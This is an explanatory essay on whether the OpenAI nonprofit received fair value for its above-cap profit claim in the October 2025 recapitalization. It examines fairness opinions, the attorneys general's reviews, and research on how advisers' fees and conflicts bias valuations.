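# Valuing a charity's claim on a company that might build transformative AI

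## What the charity owned, what it received, and why the value had to be fair

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began as a charity in 2015 and later built a business under it. On October 28, 2025, it completed a recapitalization, an exchange of existing claims on a company for new ones. The charity, OpenAI, Inc., was renamed the OpenAI Foundation that day. It gave up its right to all the profits the business might earn after investors had received a fixed maximum. In return it took about 26 percent of the shares, a special class of stock that lets it appoint the company's directors, and a warrant, a right to receive or buy more shares if stated conditions are met. The business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' interests.

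Someone had to judge whether the charity received as much as it gave up. Buildings and listed shares are valued routinely, but the old right was harder to value because it would pay nothing unless the company became enormously profitable, and nobody had ever traded anything like it. Estimates of a fair exchange varied widely. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, argued that a deal at fair market value would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the shares. At a company value of $500 billion, each percentage point is worth $5 billion, so the difference between 26 and 50 percent is $120 billion.

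### How the exchange came about

The nonprofit's certificate of incorporation is dated December 8, 2015, and OpenAI sent California a copy with its *Initial Registration Form* (2017). Under the certificate, the nonprofit holds its property irrevocably for charitable purposes, specifically funding AI research and technology for the public benefit. No part of its income or assets may benefit a director, an officer or any private person. If the nonprofit dissolves, its remaining assets must go to another charity or to a government for a public purpose.

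According to OpenAI (2024), donors gave the nonprofit $137 million in cash, along with computing credits. By 2019 it estimated that it would need something like $10 billion to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which it defined as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work." It could not raise that much in donations, so it set up a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money. The subsidiary capped the return on each investment, and the first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in. Everything above the caps belonged to the nonprofit, whose board also kept control. If the plan succeeded, OpenAI (2019) expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and employees. On that forecast, most of the company's potential value lay in the nonprofit's right to profits above the caps,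 called here the above-cap claim.

On December 27, 2024 the board proposed to undo this arrangement. A public benefit corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would hire staff to pursue charitable work in health care, education and science. OpenAI said the nonprofit would hold shares "at a fair valuation determined by independent financial advisors," but Fortune (2024) reported that it would lose its controlling role. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had already opened a review in October. In January 2025 her California counterpart, Rob Bonta, was asking how the company planned to move assets out of the charity, according to The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI’s Conversion To a For-Profit Company* (2025). The following month Elon Musk, a co-founder who now owned a competitor, bid $97.4 billion for the nonprofit, an offer OpenAI's lawyers later called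 a sham.

The board changed course on May 5, 2025. OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would keep control, but that the profit caps would still be removed and everyone would hold ordinary stock. Sam Altman, the chief executive, told employees that this was "not a sale." In *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC*, published in September, board chair Taylor (2025) put the nonprofit's future stake at more than $100 billion. The exchange closed seven weeks later, after the two attorneys general had agreed not to object.

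### Before and after

OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025), a letter from the company's lawyers to Bonta, had described the nonprofit's main assets as a capped stake and a residual stake in the for-profit company. The nonprofit received the capped stake in 2019 in exchange for assets it transferred to its new subsidiary. The residual stake was the above-cap claim. Not For Private Gain, a coalition of legal experts, nonprofits and former OpenAI employees that had opposed the original plan, compared the old and new holdings in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). The table follows that comparison and OpenAI's own account in *Our structure*.

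| | Until October 2025 | From October 28, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary share of the company | About 2 percent, subject to a cap (2023 reporting) | About 26 percent, then worth some $130 billion |
| Claim on very large success | All profits above the caps | A warrant for more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years |
| Control | Direct control of the company's management | Class N stock: power to appoint and remove directors and to approve certain changes |

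Two percent of a $500 billion company is $10 billion, so nearly all of the $130 billion had to compensate the nonprofit for its above-cap claim and any control it lost. Whether that was enough depends on what the claim was worth, and the $130 billion figure is not independent evidence of that.

After the exchange, Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, worth about $135 billion according to Fortune, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent. Any share that the Foundation should have received but did not went to these private owners.

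### The duty to obtain fair value

If the directors of an ordinary company sell an asset for too little, shareholders can vote them out, sue, or sell their shares. The nonprofit had no shares, and under the bylaws it filed in 2017, its only members were its serving directors. Members had the right to vote on any disposal of substantially all its assets, so the people who would check the board were the board's own directors. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, and *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) identifies the nonprofit's beneficiaries as "all of humanity."

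A bad price also matters more to a charity because it can amount to giving charitable property to a private person, which the 2015 certificate forbids. Suppose the charity exchanges property worth $100 for property worth $80. The other party gains $20. If that party is an investor or an employee, the charity has in effect given them that $20, even if its directors believed that accepting the low price was practical.

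The fullest public statement of the Delaware standard came from opponents of the first plan. Their April open letter, Not For Private Gain (2025), argued that directors of a charitable corporation owe a special duty to the public it serves. On the letter's reading, an act that jeopardizes the charity's assets is *ultra vires*, meaning beyond the corporation's legal power, and approval by directors with no personal interest in the deal does not cure it if the threat to the purpose or the assets is clear. The letter was advocacy against a plan that would have ended nonprofit control, and it focused mostly on control. But the rule it relied on also covers assets, including their exchange at a poor price.

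California had jurisdiction because the nonprofit operates and holds assets there. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI states that the attorney general has primary responsibility for protecting charitable assets, including those of corporations chartered elsewhere, under the state's Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act. San Francisco Foundation's *Petition to Attorney General re OpenAI* (2025), from a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations, cites the 1967 California case *Lynch v. Spilman* for the rule that everything a charitable corporation owns is dedicated exclusively to charity.

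OpenAI's lawyers answered that the case concerned a nonprofit accused of giving assets to its own members for nothing, and that nothing of the kind had happened here. They would not concede that a charitable trust covered all the nonprofit's property. But they defended the 2019 transfer by arguing that the nonprofit had received fair market value, citing an independent valuation that its board had commissioned. Both sides thus argued as if the charity was entitled to full value, but disagreed about whether it had been getting it.

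The lawyers also argued that the recapitalization was neither a sale nor a conversion, and that the petitioners wanted a valuation based on a change of control that was not going to happen. This argument has some force as an answer to Musk's bid, which was an offer to buy the nonprofit outright, but much less when applied to the above-cap claim. Under the plan described in the same letter, the nonprofit "will exchange its current economic interests" for a substantial equity stake, and such an exchange can be unfair no matter who appoints the directors. The reversal of May 2025 settled most of the argument over who would run the company but did not resolve the financial question.

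Neither state published a formula. Jennings listed fair treatment of the nonprofit, "both financially and in terms of access to OpenAI's technology," among the aims of her review. California agreed not to object, relying partly on the deal being financially fair or reasonable to the nonprofit. California has a statute on transfers by charities that run health facilities, but OpenAI's lawyers pointed out that it did not apply to a software developer. That left the general duty, which requires fair value but does not set a method, a percentage or a margin of error.

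If the nonprofit received less than fair value, the exchange itself would be open to challenge, on the Delaware theory, as beyond the nonprofit's powers. According to OpenAI, the petitioners asked Bonta to block the restructuring, have the charitable assets properly valued and distribute them to charities fully independent of OpenAI. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, had urged him to investigate and, if the facts warranted it, seek to dissolve the nonprofit and put its assets to charitable use elsewhere. The petitioners also alleged a breach of the federal conditions for tax exemption, which bar a charity from serving private interests, but OpenAI's lawyers denied it. California eventually promised not to object, on the condition that what OpenAI told the state was accurate and omitted no material fact, and the attorney general reserved all other rights.

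### The financial terms

Fair market value is the price a willing and informed buyer and seller would agree on if neither were forced to deal. If a charity that needs cash by Friday sells a house for $300,000, but the house would have sold for $400,000 after a normal few months on the market, its fair market value is $400,000. A single offer does not establish fair market value. Musk's bid, for example, came from a competitor with his own reasons to disrupt the company, and the seller was unwilling.

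Expected value is the average of all possible results, each weighted by its probability. A ticket that has a one-in-ten chance of paying $1,000, and otherwise pays nothing, has an expected value of $100. Many people would pay less than $100 for it because they dislike risk, and even less if the prize came years later.

Adjusting an expected value for the wait gives its present value, which is what a future payment is worth today. A payment *F* due in *t* years has a present value of *F*/(1 + *r*)^*t*, where *r* is the discount rate, the yearly rate at which a valuer marks down future money. At a discount rate of 7 percent, $100 due in ten years is worth about $51 today, and at 15 percent it is worth about $25. Valuers commonly raise the rate for risky payments, so two competent valuers can agree on every forecast but choose different rates, and one can reach a value about half the other's.

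A tail outcome is an unlikely result so large that it carries much of an asset's expected value. A start-up with a 98 percent chance of ending up worth $10 million and a 2 percent chance of ending up worth $50 billion has an expected value of about $1 billion, 99 percent of which comes from the larger outcome. If the true chance of that outcome is 1 percent instead of 2, the expected value drops by about half, and an investor could not learn from the start-up's accounts which figure is right. A claim that pays only on value above $10 billion would be worthless in 98 cases out of 100, but its expected value would still be $800 million. The nonprofit's above-cap claim was of this type, with far larger numbers.

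For an AI company, the tail outcome that matters most is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution. For example, AI systems might do the work of scientists and engineers so cheaply that the economy doubles in five years instead of 25. AGI, as OpenAI defines it, depends instead on what a system can do. Neither guarantees the developer large profits, because if five companies sell equally good systems, competition may pass most of the gain to their customers.

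Altman used roughly this argument to justify dropping the caps. In his May 2025 letter to employees, he wrote that the capped structure had made sense when one AGI effort looked likely to dominate, but no longer did "in a world of many great AGI companies." If he was right, the above-cap claim had lost value, and the nonprofit was giving up less than the 2019 announcement implied. But by the same reasoning, the caps had also become less of a burden on investors, who still wanted them removed. OpenAI's lawyers said many potential investors had declined to invest because the structure lacked "traditional and easy-to-understand equity interests." Some of the pressure surely came from a dislike of complexity, but an investor who was confident of never reaching a cap would have had little reason to pay for its removal. The demand is therefore at least weak evidence that the claim was worth something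 substantial.

### What investors paid for the company

OpenAI's price rose so quickly during and after the negotiations that the date of a valuation matters nearly as much as the method.

| Date | Value of the whole company | Occasion |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | $157 billion | Funding round |
| March 2025 | $300 billion | Funding round |
| October 2025 | $500 billion | Recapitalization |
| March 2026 | $852 billion | Funding round of $122 billion |
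| November 2026 | $1.25 trillion | First $11 billion of a round still open in December |

The last line is the least settled. In late September 2026 OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a value of about $1.4 trillion before the new money, as The Straits Times (2026) reported in *OpenAI targets US$30 billion in funding at US$1.4 trillion value*. A month later it had cut the valuation to $1.25 trillion, according to *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (Dina, 2026). *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that investors wired the first $11 billion on November 6. The rest has been slow to arrive. *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Financial Times report of December 1 that the company had extended the deadline, and that one financial adviser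 spoke of "lots of arm twisting" with existing investors. Fair market value assumes a willing buyer, and existing investors also have earlier stakes to protect, so the $1.25 trillion is weaker evidence than the size of the round suggests.

A headline value also overstates how much the older shares have gained, because it normally includes the cash that new investors put in. If the $852 billion valuation of March 2026 included the $122 billion raised, the older shares were worth about $730 billion. On that basis, they had gained 46 percent since the recapitalization, compared with a 70 percent rise in the headline value. The Foundation's percentage stake also shrinks whenever the company issues new shares to others.

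It is hard to say how much the nonprofit gained by bargaining, because the company's valuation kept changing. In January 2025, reports put the nonprofit's prospective stake at about $30 billion, and when the deal closed the stake was valued at $130 billion. Not For Private Gain calculated that the $30 billion was between 9 and 19 percent of the company. The 19 percent figure uses the October 2024 valuation of $157 billion, and the 9 percent figure uses the $340 billion valuation at which OpenAI was reportedly raising money in January. If the nonprofit started from 19 percent, its share grew by only about a third, and most of the increase in the stake's value came from the rise in the company's valuation. If it started from 9 percent, its share almost tripled.

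The earlier prices are also flawed evidence of what the old claim was worth. OpenAI's lawyers told Bonta in May 2025 that the investments the company had secured were conditional on near-term changes to its structure, so those investors were pricing the company they expected to own after the change. In October 2025 there was no market price for the business with the caps in force, or for the nonprofit's share of it, so the board's financial advisers had to estimate both.

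## What a fairness opinion certifies and how one is made

When a board must approve a deal with no market price to consult, it usually asks an investment bank for a fairness opinion, a letter stating that the terms are fair to a named party "from a financial point of view." Houlihan Capital's *Fairness Opinions* (2022), a guide from a valuation firm, gives two purposes for the opinion. It provides the decision-maker with essential information, and it later helps to prove that the decision-maker used reasonable business judgment. The conclusion in the letter's last paragraph can be enough for a board that wants proof, but a board that wants information needs to see how uncertain the value is.

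### How a bank produces the opinion

The board and the bank first sign an engagement letter, which specifies the question the bank will answer. For a fairness opinion, the question is whether the exchange is fair to the nonprofit, and the answer is yes or no. Boards that want a figure for what the nonprofit's claim is worth usually go to an appraiser. The letter also sets the bank's fee, part of which the bank may collect only if the deal closes.

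The company's managers then give the bank their projections of revenue, costs and investment, often for the next five or ten years. The bankers ask questions about the projections but do not audit them. In the final letter, they typically write that they have assumed the managers prepared the projections reasonably and in good faith.

The choice of projections can determine the value a bank puts on a claim like the nonprofit's. If management projects a successful company in which no investor reaches a profit cap, the claim on profits above the caps pays nothing, and a bank that uses only that forecast will value the claim at zero. To reach any other figure, the bankers need projections of much larger, less likely success and a probability for each, which ordinary corporate forecasts don't include.

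Next, the bankers choose their methods. They may discount the projected cash flows to the present, compare the company with similar listed ones, or look at the prices buyers paid in earlier deals. They vary the inputs, so each method produces a range of values. Bankers commonly draw the ranges as horizontal bars on one chart, with a vertical line at the deal price. If the line crosses most of the bars, they normally call the price fair. No rule fixes how wide a bar may be, how many the line must cross, or when the bankers may leave one out.

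Many banks then send the work to an internal fairness committee. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that oversees American brokerage firms, including investment banks. Its *5150. Fairness Opinions* requires member firms to have written procedures that state when they use a committee, how they pick its members and what qualifications those members need. A firm can choose not to use a committee for some kinds of deal, but when it does use one, people outside the deal team must take part in the review. The firm also needs a process for deciding whether the valuation analyses are appropriate, though FINRA does not prescribe the analyses.

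The letter is usually a few pages long, and most of it lists assumptions and limits. The numbers are in a separate presentation to the board. When shareholders of a listed company vote on a merger, Delaware courts require the company to give them a fair summary of the bankers' work, which is why the public can read so many of these analyses. OpenAI's nonprofit had no shareholders to give such a summary to.

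### What the letter leaves out

A bank's fairness opinion does not certify that a price is the best available. Bankers normally write that they have not compared the deal with the alternatives, and they do not advise the board to accept it. In October 2024, Fortune (2024) quoted Taylor, the board chair, promising that in any restructuring the nonprofit "receives full value for its current stake." A fairness opinion could not show that he had kept this promise, because a bank can call a price fair when it is near the bottom of the bank's range and below most of the bank's own estimates.

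The opinion also applies only as of a single date, and banks normally refuse any duty to update it. This matters more for OpenAI than for a water utility, because OpenAI's valuation rose by two-thirds in the seven months before the recapitalization. An analysis that bankers began in the spring would have been out of date by the closing. California's attorney general partly guarded against this by making his promise not to object conditional on there being no material change at OpenAI that would require it to update the information it had given him.

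The width of the range is a bigger problem. Suppose a charity owns a laboratory-testing company that will produce $40 million in cash next year. If the cash grows at a yearly rate *g* forever and the discount rate is *r*, the company is worth $40 million/(*r* − *g*). The bankers could defend any discount rate from 9 to 11 percent and any growth rate from 2 to 4 percent. The table gives the company's value in millions of dollars.

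| | Growth 2% | Growth 3% | Growth 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount rate 9% | 571 | 667 | 800 |
| Discount rate 10% | 500 | 571 | 667 |
| Discount rate 11% | 444 | 500 | 571 |

If a buyer offers $460 million, the bank can call the price fair to the charity. It could write the same letter at $780 million, which is 70 percent more. At $460 million the charity gets $111 million less than the middle estimate, and the bankers need not mention this in the letter. They have also used only one method and assumed that everyone agrees about next year's cash flow. A start-up that expects to lose money for years has no such agreed figure on which to base a valuation.

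An adviser has even more room for judgment when one hard-to-value asset is exchanged for another. Suppose, using invented figures, that an adviser valued the nonprofit's old claims at $90 billion to $190 billion, and its new shares and warrant at $130 billion to $150 billion. The ranges overlap, so the adviser could call the exchange fair. But if the old claims were worth $190 billion, the nonprofit lost at least $40 billion. If the company is worth $500 billion, the range for the old claims is 18 to 38 percent of the company, and the adviser could defend a package worth anything in between.

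In 1978 the Signal Companies, which owned just over half of a firm called UOP, bought out the other shareholders at $21 a share. Lehman Brothers gave an opinion that this price was fair to those shareholders. Two Signal officers who also sat on UOP's board had concluded in a study that the purchase was a good investment for Signal at any price up to $24. Both judgments could be correct, but in *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983) the Delaware Supreme Court found that Signal had not treated the minority shareholders fairly, in large part because UOP's outside directors never saw the study.

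### The protection it gives directors

Boards bought fairness opinions before 1985, but that year's decision in *Smith v. Van Gorkom* made them close to routine. In September 1980 the directors of Trans Union, a railcar-leasing company, approved its sale at $55 a share after a meeting of about two hours. They relied mostly on a 20-minute talk by the chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom, who had himself proposed the price to the buyer. No bank had valued the company. The chief financial officer told the directors that $55 was at the low end of the range of fair prices.

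The shares had been trading at around $38, so shareholders were getting a large premium. The Delaware Supreme Court still held that the directors had been grossly negligent, because they had not informed themselves about what the company was worth. The directors faced personal liability, and the case settled for about $23.5 million. The court said it was not requiring fairness opinions, but directors began getting them anyway, because a banker's letter costs very little compared with a settlement of that size.

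A fairness opinion helps protect directors under two parts of Delaware law. Under the business judgment rule, courts do not second-guess directors who acted on an informed basis, in good faith and without a personal stake. Delaware's corporation statute also protects directors who rely in good faith on an expert, if they chose the expert with reasonable care and reasonably believed the question was within the expert's competence. The statute also covers corporations without shares, so a charity's board can use this defense. In 1986 the legislature let corporations exempt their directors from damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty. Boards kept buying fairness opinions even though this change removed much of the original liability risk.

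All of this concerns how directors decide, so directors who honestly relied on a competent bank may avoid liability even if a poor price left the charity worse off. If the directors have a personal stake in the deal, a Delaware court can examine the price itself and treat the opinion as one piece of evidence, as happened in the UOP case. OpenAI's critics argued to the attorneys general that a charity has no power to give away its assets. Under that theory, the directors' good faith would not make the exchange valid.

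### The disclosures that FINRA requires

A bank's letter is worth less to a court, or to a shareholder, if the bank had reasons to reach the answer its client wanted. According to FINRA's *SEC Approves New NASD Rule 2290 Regarding Fairness Opinions* (2007), the rule that became Rule 5150 was meant to address such conflicts of interest, and it took effect in December 2007. It requires the bank to disclose, in the opinion:

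- whether it advised any party to the deal, and whether its pay for the opinion or the advice depends on the deal closing;
- any other significant payment that depends on the closing;
- material paid relationships with any party during the past two years, and any that both sides expect;
- whether it independently verified the company's information on which the opinion substantially rests, and if so which kinds;
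- whether a fairness committee approved or issued the opinion;
- whether the opinion covers the pay of officers, directors or employees relative to what public shareholders receive.

FINRA does not require the bank to verify anything. A bank complies by disclosing that it verified nothing.

A bank must make these disclosures only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the company will provide or describe the opinion to its public shareholders. OpenAI's nonprofit had no public shareholders, so a bank writing to its board would not have had to make them, although the requirement for written procedures would still have applied. The charity's beneficiaries were therefore entitled to less information about the bank than even a small shareholder in a listed company would be in a merger.

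### What the attorneys general relied on

Only the two states could make up for the missing shareholders. Bloomberg Tax's *Delaware AG Seeking Bank to Advise on OpenAI Restructuring* (2025) relayed a report in May that Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, planned to hire an investment bank to help complete an independent valuation of OpenAI's assets. She retained the investment bank Moelis & Company, and the law firm Pillsbury Winthrop Shaw Pittman as counsel. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), both supported Owen Lefkon, the state's director of fraud and consumer protection, in talks with OpenAI.

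Moelis therefore had a different client from the usual author of a fairness opinion. Pillsbury (2025) described its role as advising the attorney general "on behalf of the public beneficiaries" of the nonprofit, and Moelis worked for the same side. Moelis did not need OpenAI's approval to be hired or paid. It also did its work while the terms were still being negotiated, so Jennings could use that work to ask for more, whereas a board often receives its fairness opinion after the bargaining is over.

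Moelis's conclusions are much less clear. The Delaware Department of Justice described Moelis as an "independent financial advisor" retained "to fully analyze the proposed transaction." The announcement includes no value, range or opinion from Moelis. An analysis of the transaction also does not have to include the valuation of OpenAI's assets that the reports in May had described.

Jennings set out her formal position in a Statement of No Objection dated October 28, 2025. Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who had campaigned against the original restructuring, discussed it in 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, a podcast episode recorded a week later. He recalled that it opened with "something like" an approval only to the extent that the state's financial advisers considered the economics fair to the nonprofit. If he remembered correctly, Delaware made its decision depend on its own adviser's view. It is unclear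 from his paraphrase whether Moelis signed a formal opinion, gave Jennings a range, or just told her that the terms were acceptable. Whitmer thought the advisers were unlikely to have accepted an embarrassingly small warrant, but he doubted that it was large enough to match the old profit caps.

California's position has a clearer basis in the text but less support. The memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025) begins with 21 numbered undertakings on matters such as the headquarters, the safety committee and the appointment of directors. None of them sets or explains a price. In clause 22, Attorney General Bonta agrees not to object, relying on what OpenAI told him, including a representation that the deal is "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit.

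Bonta was relying on fairness here without making a finding of it. In clause 28 he adds that he is "expressly and solely" relying on the information and representations, which OpenAI has asserted to be true and accurate in all material respects, and that he knows of no facts to the contrary. The financial test is also worded more loosely than a bank's. A fairness opinion normally uses "fair" alone, but clause 22 accepts "fair or reasonable" and defines neither word.

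Bonta's office may have done financial work despite these clauses. The memorandum refers to "his advisors" without giving their names or profession, and the information he relied on includes documents from OpenAI's own advisers, possibly including a bank's full analysis. But 80,000 Hours went further than the evidence when it said that both attorneys general had hired independent financial advisers who confirmed the deal was fair, since of the two states, only Delaware named a financial adviser.

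Bonta secured stronger terms for future deals. The nonprofit must give him at least 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control of the company or to a material reduction in the rights of its special shares. He may hire experts to review such a transaction, and the nonprofit must reimburse the reasonable cost. A later attorney general could therefore commission a separate valuation at the nonprofit's expense.

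### Whether the nonprofit's board had its own opinion

According to OpenAI, "independent financial advisors" advised the nonprofit's board, which approved the terms unanimously. The company does not name the advisers or mention a fairness opinion in this account.

Press reports fill little of the gap. Fortune (2024) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had hired Goldman Sachs and Microsoft had hired Morgan Stanley to help determine how much of the restructured company Microsoft should own. Goldman was thus reportedly advising OpenAI on Microsoft's share, which is a different task from advising the charity on what it should receive from everyone else. Whitmer mentioned reports that the nonprofit had its own bankers, but he did not name any.

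A formal opinion probably exists. The wording of clause 22 closely follows the stock phrase of these letters, and it would be odd for OpenAI to make such a representation to a state without a banker's letter. The board also included experienced corporate directors, and OpenAI's lawyers came from Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz, a firm that specializes in mergers. They knew that Trans Union's directors had been found liable for approving a sale without adequate information. This is an inference from usual practice and the clause's wording, though, and it doesn't show what range a bank might have used or where 26 percent fell within it.

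When OpenAI's lawyers defended the 2019 exchange to Bonta, they made a claim about the amount, saying the exchange was at fair market value. In its public account of 2025, the company claims only that the board took advice.

### The dispute over an independent appraisal

In July 2026, two members of EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labor and philanthropic organizations, wrote that "no independent appraiser confirmed the Foundation received fair value" for what it gave up (Aguilar and Bracy 2026, *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status*). They argued that without such confirmation, a court or a regulator could require the company to transfer more equity to the Foundation. They were urging the Securities and Exchange Commission to demand fuller disclosure before OpenAI sells shares to the public, and they did not mention Moelis.

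If readers take the sentence to mean that no independent professional examined the price, Delaware's account contradicts it. Jennings hired an outside bank, Moelis, to analyze the transaction, and waited for its analysis before announcing that she would not object. The sentence may still be true if it means only that no one appraised the above-cap claim, that is, put a value on it. Neither state has announced such an appraisal, but one could have been done confidentially, and Aguilar and Bracy offered no evidence that none was. Delaware's account shows that Jennings had competent help and was satisfied enough to let the deal proceed, but not whether Moelis thought 26 percent was generous or barely adequate.

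At the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, experts disagreed about whether the nonprofit had been treated fairly. Schizer testified that it had given up significant value to other stakeholders in both a 2023 deal with Microsoft and the 2025 recapitalization, Piedmont Exedra reported. John Coates, a Harvard law professor, disputed the claim of unfair treatment and said that Schizer had offered some of his opinions without any quantitative analysis, according to Local News Matters. That is a reasonable criticism of an expert who claims a loss, and it applies equally to anyone who publicly claims the exchange was fair.

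KTVU's *Live updates* reported that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted an advisory jury's verdict and dismissed Musk's claims. The dismissal is not in itself a finding that the nonprofit got enough. Aguilar and Bracy wrote that Bonta's office had confirmed an ongoing investigation into OpenAI, though they did not claim that it concerns the price. Anyone seeking the extra equity they have in mind would have to prove a shortfall, which would require the terms of both the old claim and the new one. In November 2025, Not For Private Gain pointed out that OpenAI had disclosed neither the current profit caps nor the full economics of the warrant.

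## How fees and overlapping roles can bias the number

Because a bank can defend a wide range of values, its interests can influence the number it reports without anyone lying. A banker whose fee depends on a deal may pick the higher of two reasonable discount rates, and nobody can prove the choice wrong. In *Fairness Opinions* (1989), the classic account of this problem, the legal scholars Bebchuk and Kahan argued that banks tend to use this freedom in favor of the managers who hire them, and that courts should rely much less on the resulting opinions.

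### How an adviser's interest reaches the valuation

The most obvious conflict of interest is a fee that the bank collects only if the deal closes. When two Ohio utilities, Cleveland Electric and Toledo Edison, planned to merge in 1985, Morgan Stanley was to receive $3.794 million if they completed the merger and $350,000 if they did not. If Morgan Stanley had called the terms unfair, the merger might still have gone ahead, but the bank would have risked losing about $3.4 million.

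Some bankers answer that a seller's adviser often earns a percentage of the price and so wants a high one. Bebchuk and Kahan give an example in which the bank earns 0.1 percent of the price if the deal closes and nothing if it fails. Pushing the price from $100 million to $110 million would raise the fee from $100,000 to $110,000, so the bank gains on average only if the chance that pushing makes the deal fail is below roughly 10 percent. The sellers can gain even when the risk is higher. Suppose the chance of failure is 20 percent and the company would be worth $90 million unsold. Pushing is then worth $106 million on average to the sellers, compared with $100 million for accepting, but it cuts the bank's expected fee to $88,000.

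A bank paid a flat fee can still hope for later work. Managers also choose the bank for the next deal, and they would soon hear about a bank that had stopped a merger by insisting on a higher price. The later work can be worth far more than the opinion. For example, if a company sells $60 billion of shares to the public and pays its banks 1 percent, the banks share $600 million, so a $5 million fee for an opinion would matter little to any of them.

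The bank may also have another client in the same deal. Siming (2009) studied 1,023 mergers of American public companies between 1993 and 2008. When the seller's adviser also helped finance the buyer, sellers received lower premiums (the amount by which an offer exceeds the earlier share price) and the deals led to more lawsuits. This is consistent with a conflict of interest, but it could also arise if buyers of hard-to-sell companies are more likely to need the adviser's loan.

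All these interests affect the number through choices that look technical, such as how to define a "fair" price. It could be what the company is worth if it stays independent, what it would fetch at auction, or what hard bargaining between strangers would produce. In a Delaware case about Shell Oil, different definitions gave $53, $80 to $85, and $91 a share. According to Bebchuk and Kahan, banks also changed the test to suit the occasion. In a friendly merger they asked whether a prudent board could accept the price, but when managers wanted to resist a hostile bid, they asked whether a better offer was available.

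In March 2008, J.P. Morgan agreed to buy the failing bank Bear Stearns for $2 a share. *How Fair are Fairness Opinions?* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2008) describes how an investment bank called that price fair, then called $10 fair eight days later, after J.P. Morgan had raised its offer to calm shareholders. If the alternative to $2 was bankruptcy, both opinions could be correct, but shareholders could learn almost nothing from them about how much they could get.

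For OpenAI's nonprofit, the definition of a fair exchange could matter as much as any forecast. One definition requires only that the exchange left the nonprofit no worse off than it would have been with the profit caps in force. Under another, the nonprofit should also have received part of the company's gain from removing the caps. If that gain was $100 billion (an invented figure), an even split would have given the nonprofit another $50 billion, or ten percentage points of a $500 billion company.

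Banks also have reputations to protect, which should restrain them. Bebchuk and Kahan thought concern for reputation kept opinions within the defensible range but did little more. Their best example is Dillon Read, a bank that told the directors of the food company Stokely-Van Camp that a buyout by its managers at $55 a share was fair. Quaker Oats later paid $77 a share, but courts kept giving weight to Dillon Read's opinions.

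Steven Davidoff, another law professor, wrote *Fairness Opinions* (2006) when regulators were drafting the disclosure rule that FINRA now enforces. He doubted that disclosing conflicts would be enough, because the valuations themselves were subjective and often fell short of good practice, and he wanted professional standards for preparing them. Carney (1992), also titled *Fairness Opinions*, gave a similar diagnosis but saw no need for reform. He argued that boards buy these opinions because judges believe in a single true value and the law protects directors who rely on experts. He thought courts and investors should instead give the opinions little weight. That advice is reasonable for an investor who can look up a share price, but it helps a charity much less because its regulators may have little besides expert valuations to go on.

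### What studies of mergers found

If biased opinions help boards to accept low prices, sellers who buy an opinion should get lower prices. Makhija and Narayanan studied 1,927 deals from 1980 to 2004. Narayanan told the trade magazine Mergers & Acquisitions that the average premium over the earlier share price was 48 percent when banks provided an opinion and 54 percent when they did not. In *Fairness Opinions in Mergers and Acquisitions* (2007), the two concluded that shareholders know about the conflict and discount the opinions for it.

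The six-point gap may have another cause, because some boards have more reason than others to buy an opinion, such as those that expect a lawsuit over a low offer. Liu (2015), in *Essays on Mergers and Acquisitions*, allowed for this in a large sample from 1996 to 2011 and found that opinions did not harm shareholders.

*Are fairness opinions fair?* (Kisgen, Qian and Song, 2009) studied buyers and the companies being bought separately. Between 1994 and 2003, 80 percent of the companies being bought obtained a fairness opinion, and it made no difference to the outcome. Among buyers, 37 percent obtained one. Those buyers paid lower premiums, and lower still if several advisers gave opinions, but their returns when the deal was announced were 2.3 percent lower than those of buyers without an opinion. Perhaps the opinion helped a buyer's board to bargain, while investors took it as a sign that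 the board had doubts. The nonprofit was giving up a claim, so it is closer to the companies being bought, for which opinions made no difference.

The valuations can still be informative despite these conflicts. *The information content of fairness opinions in negotiated mergers*, a Purdue University dissertation, found that banks on the selling side valued their clients correctly on average, and that the market learned something from their figures. Banks on the buying side valued the target well above the offer price, which made the purchase look like a bargain. The overvaluation was no worse when the fee depended on closing or when the bank had an existing relationship with either company, which is evidence against the simplest explanation, that these conflicts cause the bias.

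In *Truth and Bias in M&A Target Fairness Valuations* (2019), Shaffer, a doctoral student at Harvard Business School, studied discounted cash flow valuations from 2006 to 2016 and found that they were both informative and biased. To test whether they were informative, he looked at the few deals that collapsed unexpectedly after the valuations were public, usually because regulators objected. Companies with higher valuations later had higher returns, even after he accounted for the takeover premium they had lost.

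Shaffer tested for bias by comparing the discount rate each bank used with his estimate of the rate that theory and industry practice would suggest. When the deal premium was five percentage points lower, banks raised the discount rate by an average of 0.1 points. In a typical valuation, that increase lowered the company's estimated value by about 1.5 points of premium, closing about 30 percent of the gap between the bank's estimate and the deal price. If an unbiased estimate of the nonprofit's old claim was $190 billion and the package was worth $150 billion, closing 30 percent of the gap would lower the estimate to $178 billion. Shaffer measured only the discount rate, but a bank can also adjust its forecasts.

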